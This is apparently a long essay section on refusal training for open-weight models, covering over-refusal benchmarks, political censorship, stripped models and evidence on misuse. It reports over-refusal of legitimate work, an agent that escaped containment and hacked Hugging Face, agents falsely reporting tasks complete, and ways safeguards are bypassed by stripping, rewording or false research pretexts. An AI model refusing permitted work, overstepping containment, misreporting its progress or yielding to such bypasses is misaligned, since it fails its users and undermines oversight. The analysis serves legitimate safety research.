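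Competition for attention is more plausible. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor, who thought the main defenses against misuse should be elsewhere, described companies investing heavily in testing their models and researchers "frantically trying to fix" brittle alignment techniques. Politicians' attention is limited too. Money for screening orders of synthetic DNA doesn't come out of Meta's training budget, but a minister who believes AI models are already safe may not ask for it. This version of the complaint depends on false assurance, so the same evidence is missing.

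None of these critics documents a developer that abandoned a durable safeguard to pay for refusal training, or one that dropped refusal training and spent the savings on something better. Either would be a clear case of diverted effort.

In their 2026 research agenda, Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in managing open-weight models and leave out ordinary safety training for a fairly narrow reason. They cover only techniques with distinct implications for open-weight models, meaning ones that apply to these models and that users can't trivially disable. They also leave out customer identity checks, incident reporting and acceptable-use policies, and say that strategies outside the agenda may still be crucial. The 22 researchers identify where they see a need for new technical work but don't judge whether developers should continue refusal training, so the omission doesn't support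 the complaint.

### What critics would do instead

Even people who agree that refusals are weak disagree about what should replace them. Two of the 22 researchers have backed quite different strategies in other work. Dan Hendrycks, writing with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, has argued for locking down the weights of models that people could catastrophically misuse. Rishi Bommasani, in work with Kapoor and Narayanan, wants to make resilience the central strategy.

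In his talk, Casper favors removing capabilities, so that a model is unable to help and not merely unwilling. He describes filtering dangerous biology out of the training data as a promising proof of concept. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of this approach. They class making models forget dangerous skills as nonproliferation, their term for attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, and argue that such measures usually make society less resilient. If a model can't find flaws in software, it can't help the people who want to fix them, while a motivated attacker can train another model. Casper and colleagues also consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work.

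Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses at the points where attackers have to act. Email scanners catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it, and screening can catch a suspicious DNA order regardless of where the customer got advice. *AI security policy* similarly recommends concentrating on the effects of misuse, because it rates guardrails as modestly effective for models that a company hosts but expects sophisticated users to turn to open models. These defenses also work against models stripped of their refusal training, but, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, they shift much of the burden from developers to everyone else.

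Other critics would withhold the most dangerous models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to release. Özcan and colleagues would set stricter conditions for more capable systems, perhaps giving only verified users access to some weights, along with stronger safeguards in the model and better preparation outside it. Withholding a model means giving up the benefits of openness. *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way for an AI to truly belong to its user. Even *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, with its estimate of 100,000 deaths, says that open-weight models can help safety research, and that this could matter more in the long run because the greatest danger is losing control of far more powerful systems.

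How much withholding can achieve depends on how long it works. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models at any given time and restricting a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of matching a given level of capability falls quickly. She says that a capability that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A permanent ban would therefore have to cover more and more people and equipment.

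Toner concludes that society should treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies know what is coming and can prepare, for example by strengthening the computer systems that run essential services or stockpiling protective equipment. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen this period. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan put the delay at a few months at most and want governments to invest in preparation immediately. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run. The disagreement is thus partly about how much time restrictions can add, and whether enforcing them is worth the loss of freedom.

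Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record of the patient, coordinated work that preparation requires. Toner warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly.

Most of these alternatives target weapons and hacking, and would not prevent many everyday harms. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out an entire scientific field can create a durable safeguard, but that filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not. Writing a threatening message takes no specialist knowledge that a developer could remove, and screening DNA orders won't help the recipient of a threat.

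## What refusals cost legitimate users, and the case for models that do not refuse

Some critics call refusal training security theater because it fails to stop determined misusers. Others object that a novelist, a nurse or a security analyst who asks a sensitive question for a good reason may get no answer. Some people also think that the owner of the computer, not the developer of the model, should decide which questions the model answers.

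### The owner's right to decide

Eric Hartford's essay *Uncensored Models* (2023) is an early statement of this view. Hartford, who makes modified models, argued that no single set of values suits everyone. Many open models of the time had learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers, and Hartford thought these refusals reflected American popular culture and a liberal political outlook. He wanted Republicans, Democrats, Christians and Muslims each to have a model of their own. He added that anyone who wants to build such a model needs to start from one without somebody else's values in it.

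Hartford also argues from ownership. A toaster, a car and a knife do what their owners want, and he sees no reason why a model on his own computer should refuse his requests. He also points out that being curious about how to build a bomb is legal, and quite different from building one.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told NPR in 2026 that AI is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. His larger concern is that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever". *Open Questions On Open Weights* raises a similar concern, suggesting that open weights could determine whether people live as free yeomen or corporate serfs.

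The comparison with tools is only partly convincing. People who own cars and knives still have to respect other people's safety, and manufacturers often fit dangerous tools with guards that the owner can take off. Unlike a search engine, a model can also encourage its user. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research center, told NPR that he worries less about the information a model provides once its refusals are removed than about its ability to cheerfully encourage someone who is planning an attack.

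Hartford thinks popular public chatbots should resist dangerous questions, so his argument mainly concerns people who run a model themselves, who can already remove the refusals. His argument therefore gives a developer little reason to skip refusal training, provided the developer doesn't try to prevent its removal. Better tamper resistance would be a real loss to someone like Hartford, because it would take away his choice to remove refusals.

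Some developers release models that refuse very little. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, 2024) describes Nous Research's model as "neutrally-aligned", meaning it should follow instructions exactly and raise no moral objections. Nous evaluated its successor, Hermes 4, with a test that scores models higher for answering requests that other models tend to refuse. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a score of 57.1 for Hermes 4 and 5.6 for OpenAI's larger open-weight model. The test rewards refusal in three categories, so even Nous doesn't think a model should follow every instruction.

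Nous built the largest version of Hermes 4 on Meta's Llama 3.1. Because Llama's weights are open, Nous could publicly disagree with Meta about refusals by releasing a modified model under its own name, which is close to what Hartford wanted.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

Most requests are nothing like those a model would refuse, so ordinary conversations aren't a very efficient way to study over-refusal. Researchers instead write harmless prompts that look harmful. *XSTest* (2023) introduced this method and found that several leading models refused safe requests because they were too sensitive to particular words and phrases. In one configuration, Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that the question wasn't meaningful.

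*OR-Bench* (2024) applied the method on a much larger scale, with 80,000 prompts that only seem harmful, including a subset of 1,000 difficult ones, and reported results for 32 models. It also has 600 toxic prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

These older tests are becoming less useful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models score close to the best possible on them. It also distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by a separate filter, which a single refusal rate can combine. Anthropic's Opus 5 refused 6.2 percent of OR-Bench's difficult prompts, and a filter blocked another 17.4 percent, leaving 23.6 percent unanswered. Open-weight models often run without such a filter, so figures for closed models can greatly overstate how much refusal training harms legitimate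 users.

Some of the most detailed figures for open-weight models come from Reflection AI, which introduced its first model, Beam, in November 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with 100 human-written conversations in each of 15 areas, such as fraud, self-harm and chemical weapons. Annotators sorted the requests into four levels, from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with two gray areas in between. Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. It complied with 87.7 percent of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8 percent of the acceptable requests in the gray area, where many professionals' questions probably fall.

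All of these requests concern sensitive subjects, so they reveal little about everyday use. Reflection also ran 13 open-weight models on 100,000 ordinary English prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, and the models refused between 1.7 and 4.3 percent of them. Some of these prompts may have been harmful, so the rate of over-refusal may be lower.

The table compares five of the models on both tests. Its figures include redirected requests as well as refusals, and those for harmful requests are averages across the 15 areas.

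| Model | Ordinary prompts refused or redirected | Harmful requests refused or redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.4% | 88.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 4.8% | 84.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.7% | 74.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.7% | 46.5% |

Beam refused almost twice as many harmful requests as DeepSeek V4 Flash, but less than one percentage point more of the ordinary prompts. Reflection designed the first test and its own model did well, so some caution is warranted. But OpenAI's model also refused far more harmful requests than DeepSeek's, and only about two percentage points more of the ordinary prompts. Stricter refusals seem to affect most everyday users very little.

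The trade-off is much clearer for sensitive requests. During one stage of Beam's safety training, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 percent in relative terms, while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent. A later stage reversed about half of the rise in refusals and most of the fall in compliance. In an early experiment, Reflection gave the same safety training to a model five times as large. Over-refusal fell by nearly half, and performance on harmful requests got only about 3 percent worse. This suggests that more capable models can be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, although the trade-off didn't disappear.

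A model's refusal rate can also vary widely with the subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) used biology research prompts at several levels of risk, and measured refusal rates from 0.6 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 to 94.9 percent for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate research requests. But in Reflection's tests, Kimi K2.6 refused only 2.6 percent of ordinary prompts and about half of the harmful requests about biological weapons. If both sets of results are right, it was refusing many biologists without reliably refusing people who asked about weapons.

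### Work that looks like misuse

The best-documented case is computer security, where defenders have to study the same code as attackers and use the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models refused 12.2 percent of them overall. The open-weight model, Llama 3.3, refused 6.6 percent, and the strictest closed model refused 19.5 percent. Refusals were most common when students wanted to make a system harder to attack (43.8 percent) or analyze malicious software (34.3 percent). These figures count evasive and overly general answers as refusals, and all three models date from 2024.

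The models refused students more often when they explained that they had permission. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, compared with 11.6 percent of the others. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that training may have made models more likely to refuse requests containing such claims because attackers make them too. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about what a model cannot know also applies to defenders, since a model that can't check who is asking will refuse some of them as well as help some attackers.

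In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes the intruder as an agent built with OpenAI technology that had escaped containment. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to use commercial models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

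Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told AsiaOne that a safety regime puts defenders at a disadvantage if it restricts them while attackers can still get capable models. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, thought AI companies should control who gets which capabilities instead of abandoning safeguards. OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program.

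The episode is weak evidence against refusal training on open-weight models. The models that blocked the work were closed, and GLM-5.2 itself refused or redirected 71.7 percent of harmful hacking requests in Reflection's test. Hugging Face doesn't mention modifying GLM-5.2, so the model was apparently good enough for the work with its moderate refusals intact.

Rewording a request can also help. In TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), staff at the security company ExtraHop discussed a lab exercise in which many models refused to investigate attacks on a known Windows flaw. Most completed the task once the staff described the suspicious network behavior without naming the flaw, but one major model refused every version. A team under attack may not have time to reword its requests. Campbell and colleagues add that an automated agent can't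 reword a refused request as a person would, and might report a task as complete when it isn't.

For other kinds of work, the evidence is mostly examples rather than measurements. Hartford complains that many models won't help write novels whose characters rape, torture and murder. Hunter told NPR that police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. People who study extremist propaganda and moderators who sort threats from jokes need a model to process material that refusal training teaches it to avoid. To prevent an overdose, a nurse may ask what dose of a painkiller is fatal, but someone who intends to overdose may ask the same question.

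Over-refusal rates count all of these cases equally, but the losses are very different. The novelist may waste an afternoon and the nurse can probably look up the dose, but a security team delayed by an hour could lose control of its network.

### Refusals that serve a government

Some refusals protect a government and do nothing for public safety. China's generative AI rules, in effect since August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the time and BaiChuan, another Chinese model, 60 percent, while models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The gap was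 much smaller for less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu think regulation may be an important cause, but caution that their study can't prove it.

To isolate the effect of politics, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity that differed only in their place names and the word for the government. DeepSeek refused 90 percent of the requests set in China but only 11 percent of those set abroad. Ordinary caution can't easily explain this gap, since a peaceful petition is no more dangerous in Shanghai than in Atlanta. Chinese models were also more reluctant to help people organize than to help them express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government.

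An average refusal rate can hide this pattern. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of English prompts about social issues, compared with 3.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but many of DeepSeek's refusals involved topics such as freedom of speech in China. A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7 percent when asked in English.

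Political restrictions in a model's weights also affect users in countries whose laws don't require them. Liu and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the effect came from the weights and how much from the services running the models, although they also saw the effect among open-weight models.

Evidence is mixed on whether other developers can remove such restrictions. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's influence. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more successful case. One of DeepSeek's models produced the claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China, but a model researchers derived from it produced the opposite one.

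Removing refusals wouldn't end all censorship, because a model can also censor by giving false answers. Pan and Xu rated about 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. A copy with its refusals removed might still give the same answer.

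Political refusals are the best support for Weidmann's complaint about who sets the limits. They are a poor reason to stop training models to refuse requests for weapons, because developers in most countries are free to drop the political refusals and keep the weapons ones. But they are a reason against making refusals impossible to remove, since the same technique would protect government censorship.

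### Who will take the trouble to strip a model

Supporters of refusal training can answer complaints about over-refusal by pointing out that users can remove the refusals. Critics use the same fact to argue that refusals don't stop misusers. Both sides have to apply it consistently, so if removal is so easy that refusals don't deter misusers, then refusals also aren't much of a burden on legitimate users with the skill to remove them.

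Suppose that if nobody could remove a model's refusals, they would prevent harm worth *H* and impose a burden of *C* on legitimate users. Let *m* be the share of that harm that would come from people who remove the refusals, and *u* the share of the burden that legitimate users avoid by removing them. If we ignore the developer's own expenses, refusals are worth having when *H*(1 − *m*) is greater than *C*(1 − *u*).

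As an invented example, let *H* be 100 and *C* be 40. If stripping removes half of each, refusals prevent harm worth 50 and impose losses of 20 on legitimate users. They are still worthwhile, as they would be for any equal shares below 100 percent. Easy stripping can change this only if it removes unequal shares of the benefit and the losses. For instance, if *m* is 80 percent and *u* is 10 percent, the benefit falls to 20 but the losses fall only to 36, so refusals do more harm than good.

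That second case is plausible because many legitimate users can't or won't remove a model's refusals. People who use an open-weight model through someone else's service have no access to its weights. A hospital or bank may not want to explain to a regulator why it removed a safety feature, and a cautious person may not trust a copy that a stranger has modified. Other users lack the skill. In *The safety penalty*, a post for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) points out that Hugging Face works with open-weight models for a living and could switch quickly when other models refused. Bianco thinks most organizations couldn't.

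However, legitimate users have remedies short of stripping. They can reword a request or choose another intact model, as ExtraHop and Hugging Face did, and companies without the necessary skills can buy a product that does the switching for them. TechTarget reports that a coalition of 15 security vendors has proposed a design in which one model can easily replace another that refuses. Misusers can also reword requests and switch models, but they will find it harder to get into a program that checks who they are. (None of this helps if every available model lacks the knowledge, which is one drawback of pretraining filtering.)

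These remedies reduce *C*, so over-refusal probably isn't a decisive objection to reasonably well-targeted refusal training. The objection is stronger against a model that turns away half of the biologists who use it, especially if it still answers many questions about weapons. The benefit of refusals depends on *m*, and therefore on how many of the people who want harmful help bother to get a stripped model.

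## Do people who want harmful help go and get a stripped model?

Nobody knows how many people who want harmful help get a stripped model. In public accounts of attacks and on cybercriminal forums, ordinary AI products turn up much more often than stripped ones. This could be because refusals discourage people from looking further, or because an intact model had already given them what they wanted.

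Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how reliably intact models refuse and how many people then find a model that complies. Researchers have tested refusals many times, but hardly anyone has studied what people do after a model refuses them.

### How much intact models refuse

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a pilot test of how AI models respond to people planning attacks. The group, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Every request was a single question in English, and the testers never tried again after a refusal.

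The models fully refused 57 percent of the requests. In another 15 percent, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so a test of only the opening words would have counted these as refusals. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what they could easily find with a web search. Two of the 27 models were stripped, which lowers the refusal rate a little. If each model received the same number of requests, the 25 intact ones refused about 61 percent.

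The models refused around 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. Tech Against Terrorism calls the circulation of stripped models a major national security concern, but it still wants developers to extend refusal training beyond the most recognizable threats. It evidently thinks the training is worth improving even though people can remove it.

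The user's stated reason also made a large difference. Models complied with 17 percent of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent of those that claimed to be for research, although the technical content was identical. Someone who is refused may therefore find it easier to give the same model a different reason than to get a stripped one.

The pilot probably understates how much help a persistent person could get, since real users can ask follow-up questions. It also covered only 26 of the about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse the organization has identified.

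Closed models in the pilot were not consistently safer than open-weight ones. The two safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Hosted chatbots also varied widely in a test described by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as would-be attackers and questioned ten leading chatbots. Eight helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time, while Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent of its responses.

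*The Safety Divide*, a study by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, reports similarly uneven results for 17 intact open-weight models. ADL put ten prompts to each model ten times. The models produced harmful content in 68 percent of responses about silencers and untraceable homemade guns, and in 44 percent of responses to a request for the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops, though most of that information was wrong. ADL identified harmful content largely by searching for keywords and calls the study exploratory, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the results match the pilot's finding that an intact model often helps people who have given it good reason to refuse.

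### What a stripped model adds

Sokhansanj (2025), whose audit *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found more than 8,600 modified models, also tested 20 modified models and 5 intact ones with 50 unsafe prompts. The intact models complied with 19.2 percent of the prompts on average, and the modified ones with 80.0 percent. One of the largest increases was for requests for harmful instructions, such as help designing a phishing scam, where compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75 percent. Larger modified models were no more compliant than smaller ones.

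The two stripped models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot complied with a higher share of requests, 89 and 100 percent, but these figures aren't directly comparable with Sokhansanj's, whose prompts included election disinformation and content that breaks Chinese regulations. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a different set of harmful prompts. Models without safeguards answered 69 percent of them, compared with 23 percent for those with safeguards. The gap is large in every test, though its size varies.

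Someone refused by an intact model therefore has something to gain from a stripped one. How much depends on the task, because a model that complies may not be competent. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, found that 41 percent of the stripped models and copies it catalogued have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. A model of this size can write a threatening letter well, but it may get chemistry wrong, and the people who most need its help are the least likely to notice the mistakes.

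### Why the supply says little about misuse

10a Labs counted 3,471 original stripped models published on one large hosting platform between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. People released about 89 originals a month until someone automated much of the work in late 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

These numbers measure supply, and much of it may go unused. Three accounts made 52 percent of the repackaged copies, partly through automated conversion. Compressed models made up almost half of the models in Sokhansanj's audit but only about a tenth of the downloads.

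Downloads are closer to actual use, but they don't show how many people use a model either. The platform doesn't publish figures for individual users. Someone who rents a new cloud server each time may download the same model repeatedly, and a single download can supply an app with thousands of customers. The modified models in the audit had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular Alibaba model with its refusals intact. That total probably includes some models built for fiction and never stripped, because Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay".

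Lin and colleagues' download figures are even harder to interpret because the researchers count any model that lacks safeguards as "uncensored", including base models. They identified 11,598 such models, 25 of which had more than a million downloads. The most popular, with almost 20 million, is a base model from the French company Mistral that never had any refusal training to remove.

Evidence from computers running models is scarce. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes an internet scan in which two security research teams found 175,108 self-hosted model servers that their owners had left open to the public. On at least 201 of them, or about 0.1 percent, the model had been given standard instructions to ignore its safeguards. The true number may be higher, because the scan captured only some of the instructions. The count is also weak evidence about stripping, because instructions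 don't change a model's weights and a careful criminal is unlikely to leave a server open to strangers.

Applications built on stripped models give a better idea of what people want the models for than even an exact count of users, which would mix misusers with novelists, security analysts and people who simply dislike refusals. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on a code-hosting site and classed 25 percent as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent.

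The 25 percent figure is weakly supported because an AI model sorted the applications, and 10a Labs neither had people check the results nor measured the model's error rate. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review each application by hand, and judged only 14 of 229, or about 6 percent, to be malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or stories. The two teams searched at different times and used different definitions, so each figure could be reasonable on its own terms, but the true share remains very uncertain. Most of the applications probably have few users, since those in the 10a Labs survey averaged about seven stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks.

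10a Labs' data on timing may be more useful for judging deterrence. People published about 30 new applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the jump in the number of stripped models and at about the time that popular software was making such models easier to install and run. 10a Labs concludes that the number of new applications follows ease of use more closely than the supply of models. If that is right, inconvenience was holding back even people with the skill to build software. It may deter casual misusers more, since they have less skill and patience.

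Someone who doesn't want to install anything has fewer choices. In October 2025, Sokhansanj checked a large service that sells access to hosted models and found one uncensored model among 529. But 10a Labs found 110 applications with links to a messaging app, where people with no technical knowledge can chat with a stripped model.

### What cybercriminals use

Cybercrime forums offer rare evidence of what people choose when they have already shown an interest in breaking the law. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched an archive of these forums for discussions of AI. Their main sample contains 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, of which they analyzed more than 3,200 closely.

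Most people who had adopted AI used mainstream products. Sellers regularly advertised services with the guardrails removed, supposedly retrained for crime, and many forum members asked for free access. But Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of whether these services were useful. They cite an earlier analysis of 160 threads, which also found that people mostly tried to adopt mainstream tools or use prompts to get around their refusals, and had little success with custom-made criminal tools.

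Hughes and colleagues see encouraging evidence that guardrails are helping to stop new kinds of harm from growing. This is some of the most direct support for the deterrence argument, since anyone on these forums could have found a stripped model with modest effort. But refusals are only one possible reason for what they saw. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts, which have circulated on these forums for years. A beginner who already has a working script would gain very little from an AI model, even a stripped one.

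Most of this evidence predates 2026, and both open-weight and closed models have become much better at hacking since then. A stripped model that was worse than an old script in 2024 may now be worth installing.

NPR reports an example of displacement on a cybercrime forum. A user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails, and another user recommended a program that removes them. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that people in a criminal community can learn from each other that stripped models exist, while not knowing this is one of the main obstacles for a casual misuser acting alone.

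People who make sexual abuse images of children seem more willing to modify models. Hughes and colleagues cite research which found that abuse communities retrain models, partly to suit their purposes and partly to get around restrictions. This is probably because these offenders want such material repeatedly, which makes setting up a modified model worth the effort. A person who wants to send one threatening message has much less reason to do so. The share of misusers who turn to stripped models therefore probably varies widely by type of harm, and a single figure for all types would not show this.

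### Attacks in which someone used AI

Tech Against Terrorism tracks public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The link doesn't mean that AI caused the deaths, or that the attacks would have failed without it. The organization didn't say in its announcement how many cases involved stripped models.

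*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reviews the year's incidents, and the German broadcaster DW mentions attacks and foiled plots in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria. Two of the best-known American cases involved ChatGPT, an ordinary hosted product. DW reports that the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California used it to generate images of burning cities. According to the OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Aided Florida State University Shooter* (2026), lawyers for victims of the April 2025 shooting there say the accused gunman was in constant communication with ChatGPT and may have received advice on the attack.

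GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists three more cases from 2025. A man who died in an explosion in Las Vegas had used generative AI in his planning. A 16-year-old used it to draft a manifesto and prepare for a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. In New York, a man arrested for throwing an explosive device onto subway tracks claimed AI had helped him make it. GNET says it is hard to determine what AI contributed in any of these cases.

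Two of these five incidents involved an ordinary product, and none of the accounts shows that an attacker used a stripped model. There is too little evidence to classify the other three. The clearest reference to a stripped model comes from NPR, which reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a New York skyscraper. The claim is unverified, and we don't know whether the answers were any good.

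Organized groups may also rely on models that still have safeguards. Groups linked to ISIS and al-Qaeda have obtained operational help by getting around safety filters, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026). There would be no filters to get around on a stripped model running on the group's own computer. (The OECD's summary is itself AI-generated, so it shouldn't carry much weight.)

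However, public cases are biased toward hosted models like ChatGPT, where conversations are easier to discover. The company's staff may notice a conversation, or investigators may request it later. If someone runs a model on their own computer, police have to find the computer, get into it and recognize what they are looking at, and the software may not have saved the conversation.

This could greatly distort the count. Suppose 100 attackers use AI, 70 of them with an ordinary product and 30 with a stripped model. If investigators discover the AI use in 60 percent of the ordinary cases but only 10 percent of the stripped-model cases, the public will hear about 42 attackers who used ordinary products and 3 who used stripped models. Stripped models would account for about 7 percent of known cases, although the true figure was 30 percent. The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can correct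 for the bias.

Publicity may add to this. The families of the Florida victims plan to sue over ChatGPT, a well-known product of a wealthy company. If an anonymous hobbyist had uploaded a stripped model instead, lawyers would have hardly anyone to sue and journalists would have much less of a story.

Even if the sample were perfect, it wouldn't show that refusals work. Some of what these people asked for was harmless on its face. The suspect in the California fire also asked about legal responsibility for a fire started by a fallen cigarette, which a law student might ask too. Others apparently got dangerous help from products that were supposed to refuse. The cases do support one assumption behind the deterrence argument, that even people with serious intentions often use whatever product they already have. It's unclear how many of them would have stopped if that product had refused.

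### Grok and the effect of weak defaults

A product that refuses too little shows what people do when refusals don't get in their way. In January 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, had it turn pictures of real people into sexualized and violent images without their consent. Hughes and colleagues note that Grok's promoters had openly advertised its image generator as having very few restrictions on sexual content. The episode led to calls to ban the whole platform.

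People could already make such images without Grok. Sokhansanj points out that they routinely use open image generators to create pornography and fraudulent deepfakes, and that running and modifying these generators at home is more common than running and modifying language models. Grok let people make the images with a short request in an app they already had open. The outcry after the feature was added to X suggests that many people started making them only then, and so that the mild inconvenience of installing a modified generator had been holding them back.

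But Grok differs from an open-weight model in ways that limit the comparison. It is a hosted product, so nobody had to strip anything, and the company behind it could tighten the restrictions for everyone at once. Grok was also part of a social network where people could see and copy what others were making, and the company advertised that sexual content was welcome. Someone running a compliant language model on a laptop gets none of that encouragement. The episode also doesn't show how many users would have found another tool if Grok had refused them from the start.

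Some people who got harmful help from ordinary models would probably have turned to a stripped one if they had been refused. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, describes a US federal case against a former gymnastics and dance instructor. Investigators say he used several AI tools, including Grok, to make sexually abusive images from photographs of children he knew, and that they identified more than 50 girls. No court has ruled on the allegations. Someone who already uses several tools is unlikely to give up because one of them refuses.

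The closest parallel to Grok among open-weight models is a popular app that relies on the model's own refusals and adds no filter. Removing refusal training from the app's model could have a similar effect.

### How to measure deterrence directly

An experiment could measure deterrence by randomly assigning people an assistant that refuses or one that complies, then recording how many in each group get the help they wanted from any source. Without the group whose assistant complies, researchers would wrongly credit refusals with stopping people who lost interest for other reasons.

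This experiment could use minor rule-breaking, since running it with bomb instructions would be unethical. Researchers might offer participants a small bonus for a persuasive product review, tell them that inventing one is against the rules, and record who asks the assistant to write a fake. Everyone would also have access to a second assistant that complies, which would take one click to reach for some participants, five minutes to set up for others, and an hour for the rest.

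If 90 percent of those who ask a compliant assistant end up with a fake review, compared with 60 percent of those who ask one that refuses, the refusals have stopped 30 people in every 100, after allowing for those who switched. Repeating the comparison at each level of effort would show how quickly this benefit disappears as alternatives become easier to reach, which would help predict what happens when stripped models become simpler to install. The results would apply best to casual misuse, since someone who gives up on a fake review might be far more persistent about revenge.

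Real-world behavior is harder to follow. A company that hosts an open-weight model can see whether a user rewords a refused request or stops asking, but not whether that user switches to another program. Researchers could record volunteers' use of every AI tool, but serious misusers are rare and unlikely to volunteer. If 1 person in 1,000 sought seriously harmful help in a year, a panel of 100,000 would include about 100 of them. If a tenth of those went on to a stripped model, the study would record only about 10 people doing so.

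When a company restricts a product like Grok, researchers could also compare the number of abusive images that victims report before and after, whichever tool produced them. If they counted only images from that product, the restriction would look effective even if every user had switched to another tool. Studies of displacement in crime and suicide prevention face the same problem.

Police could also examine the devices in every case of a particular crime, such as stalking or making explosives, whether or not they suspect that AI was involved. They would record which models the person had used, whether any were stripped, and if so, whether the person had downloaded them shortly after a refusal. This would remove much of the bias in the known cases and give a first estimate of how many offenders use stripped models. It would still miss everyone who gave up after a refusal and never committed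 the crime, so it could not replace the experiment.

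## What crime and suicide prevention show about barriers that are easy to get round

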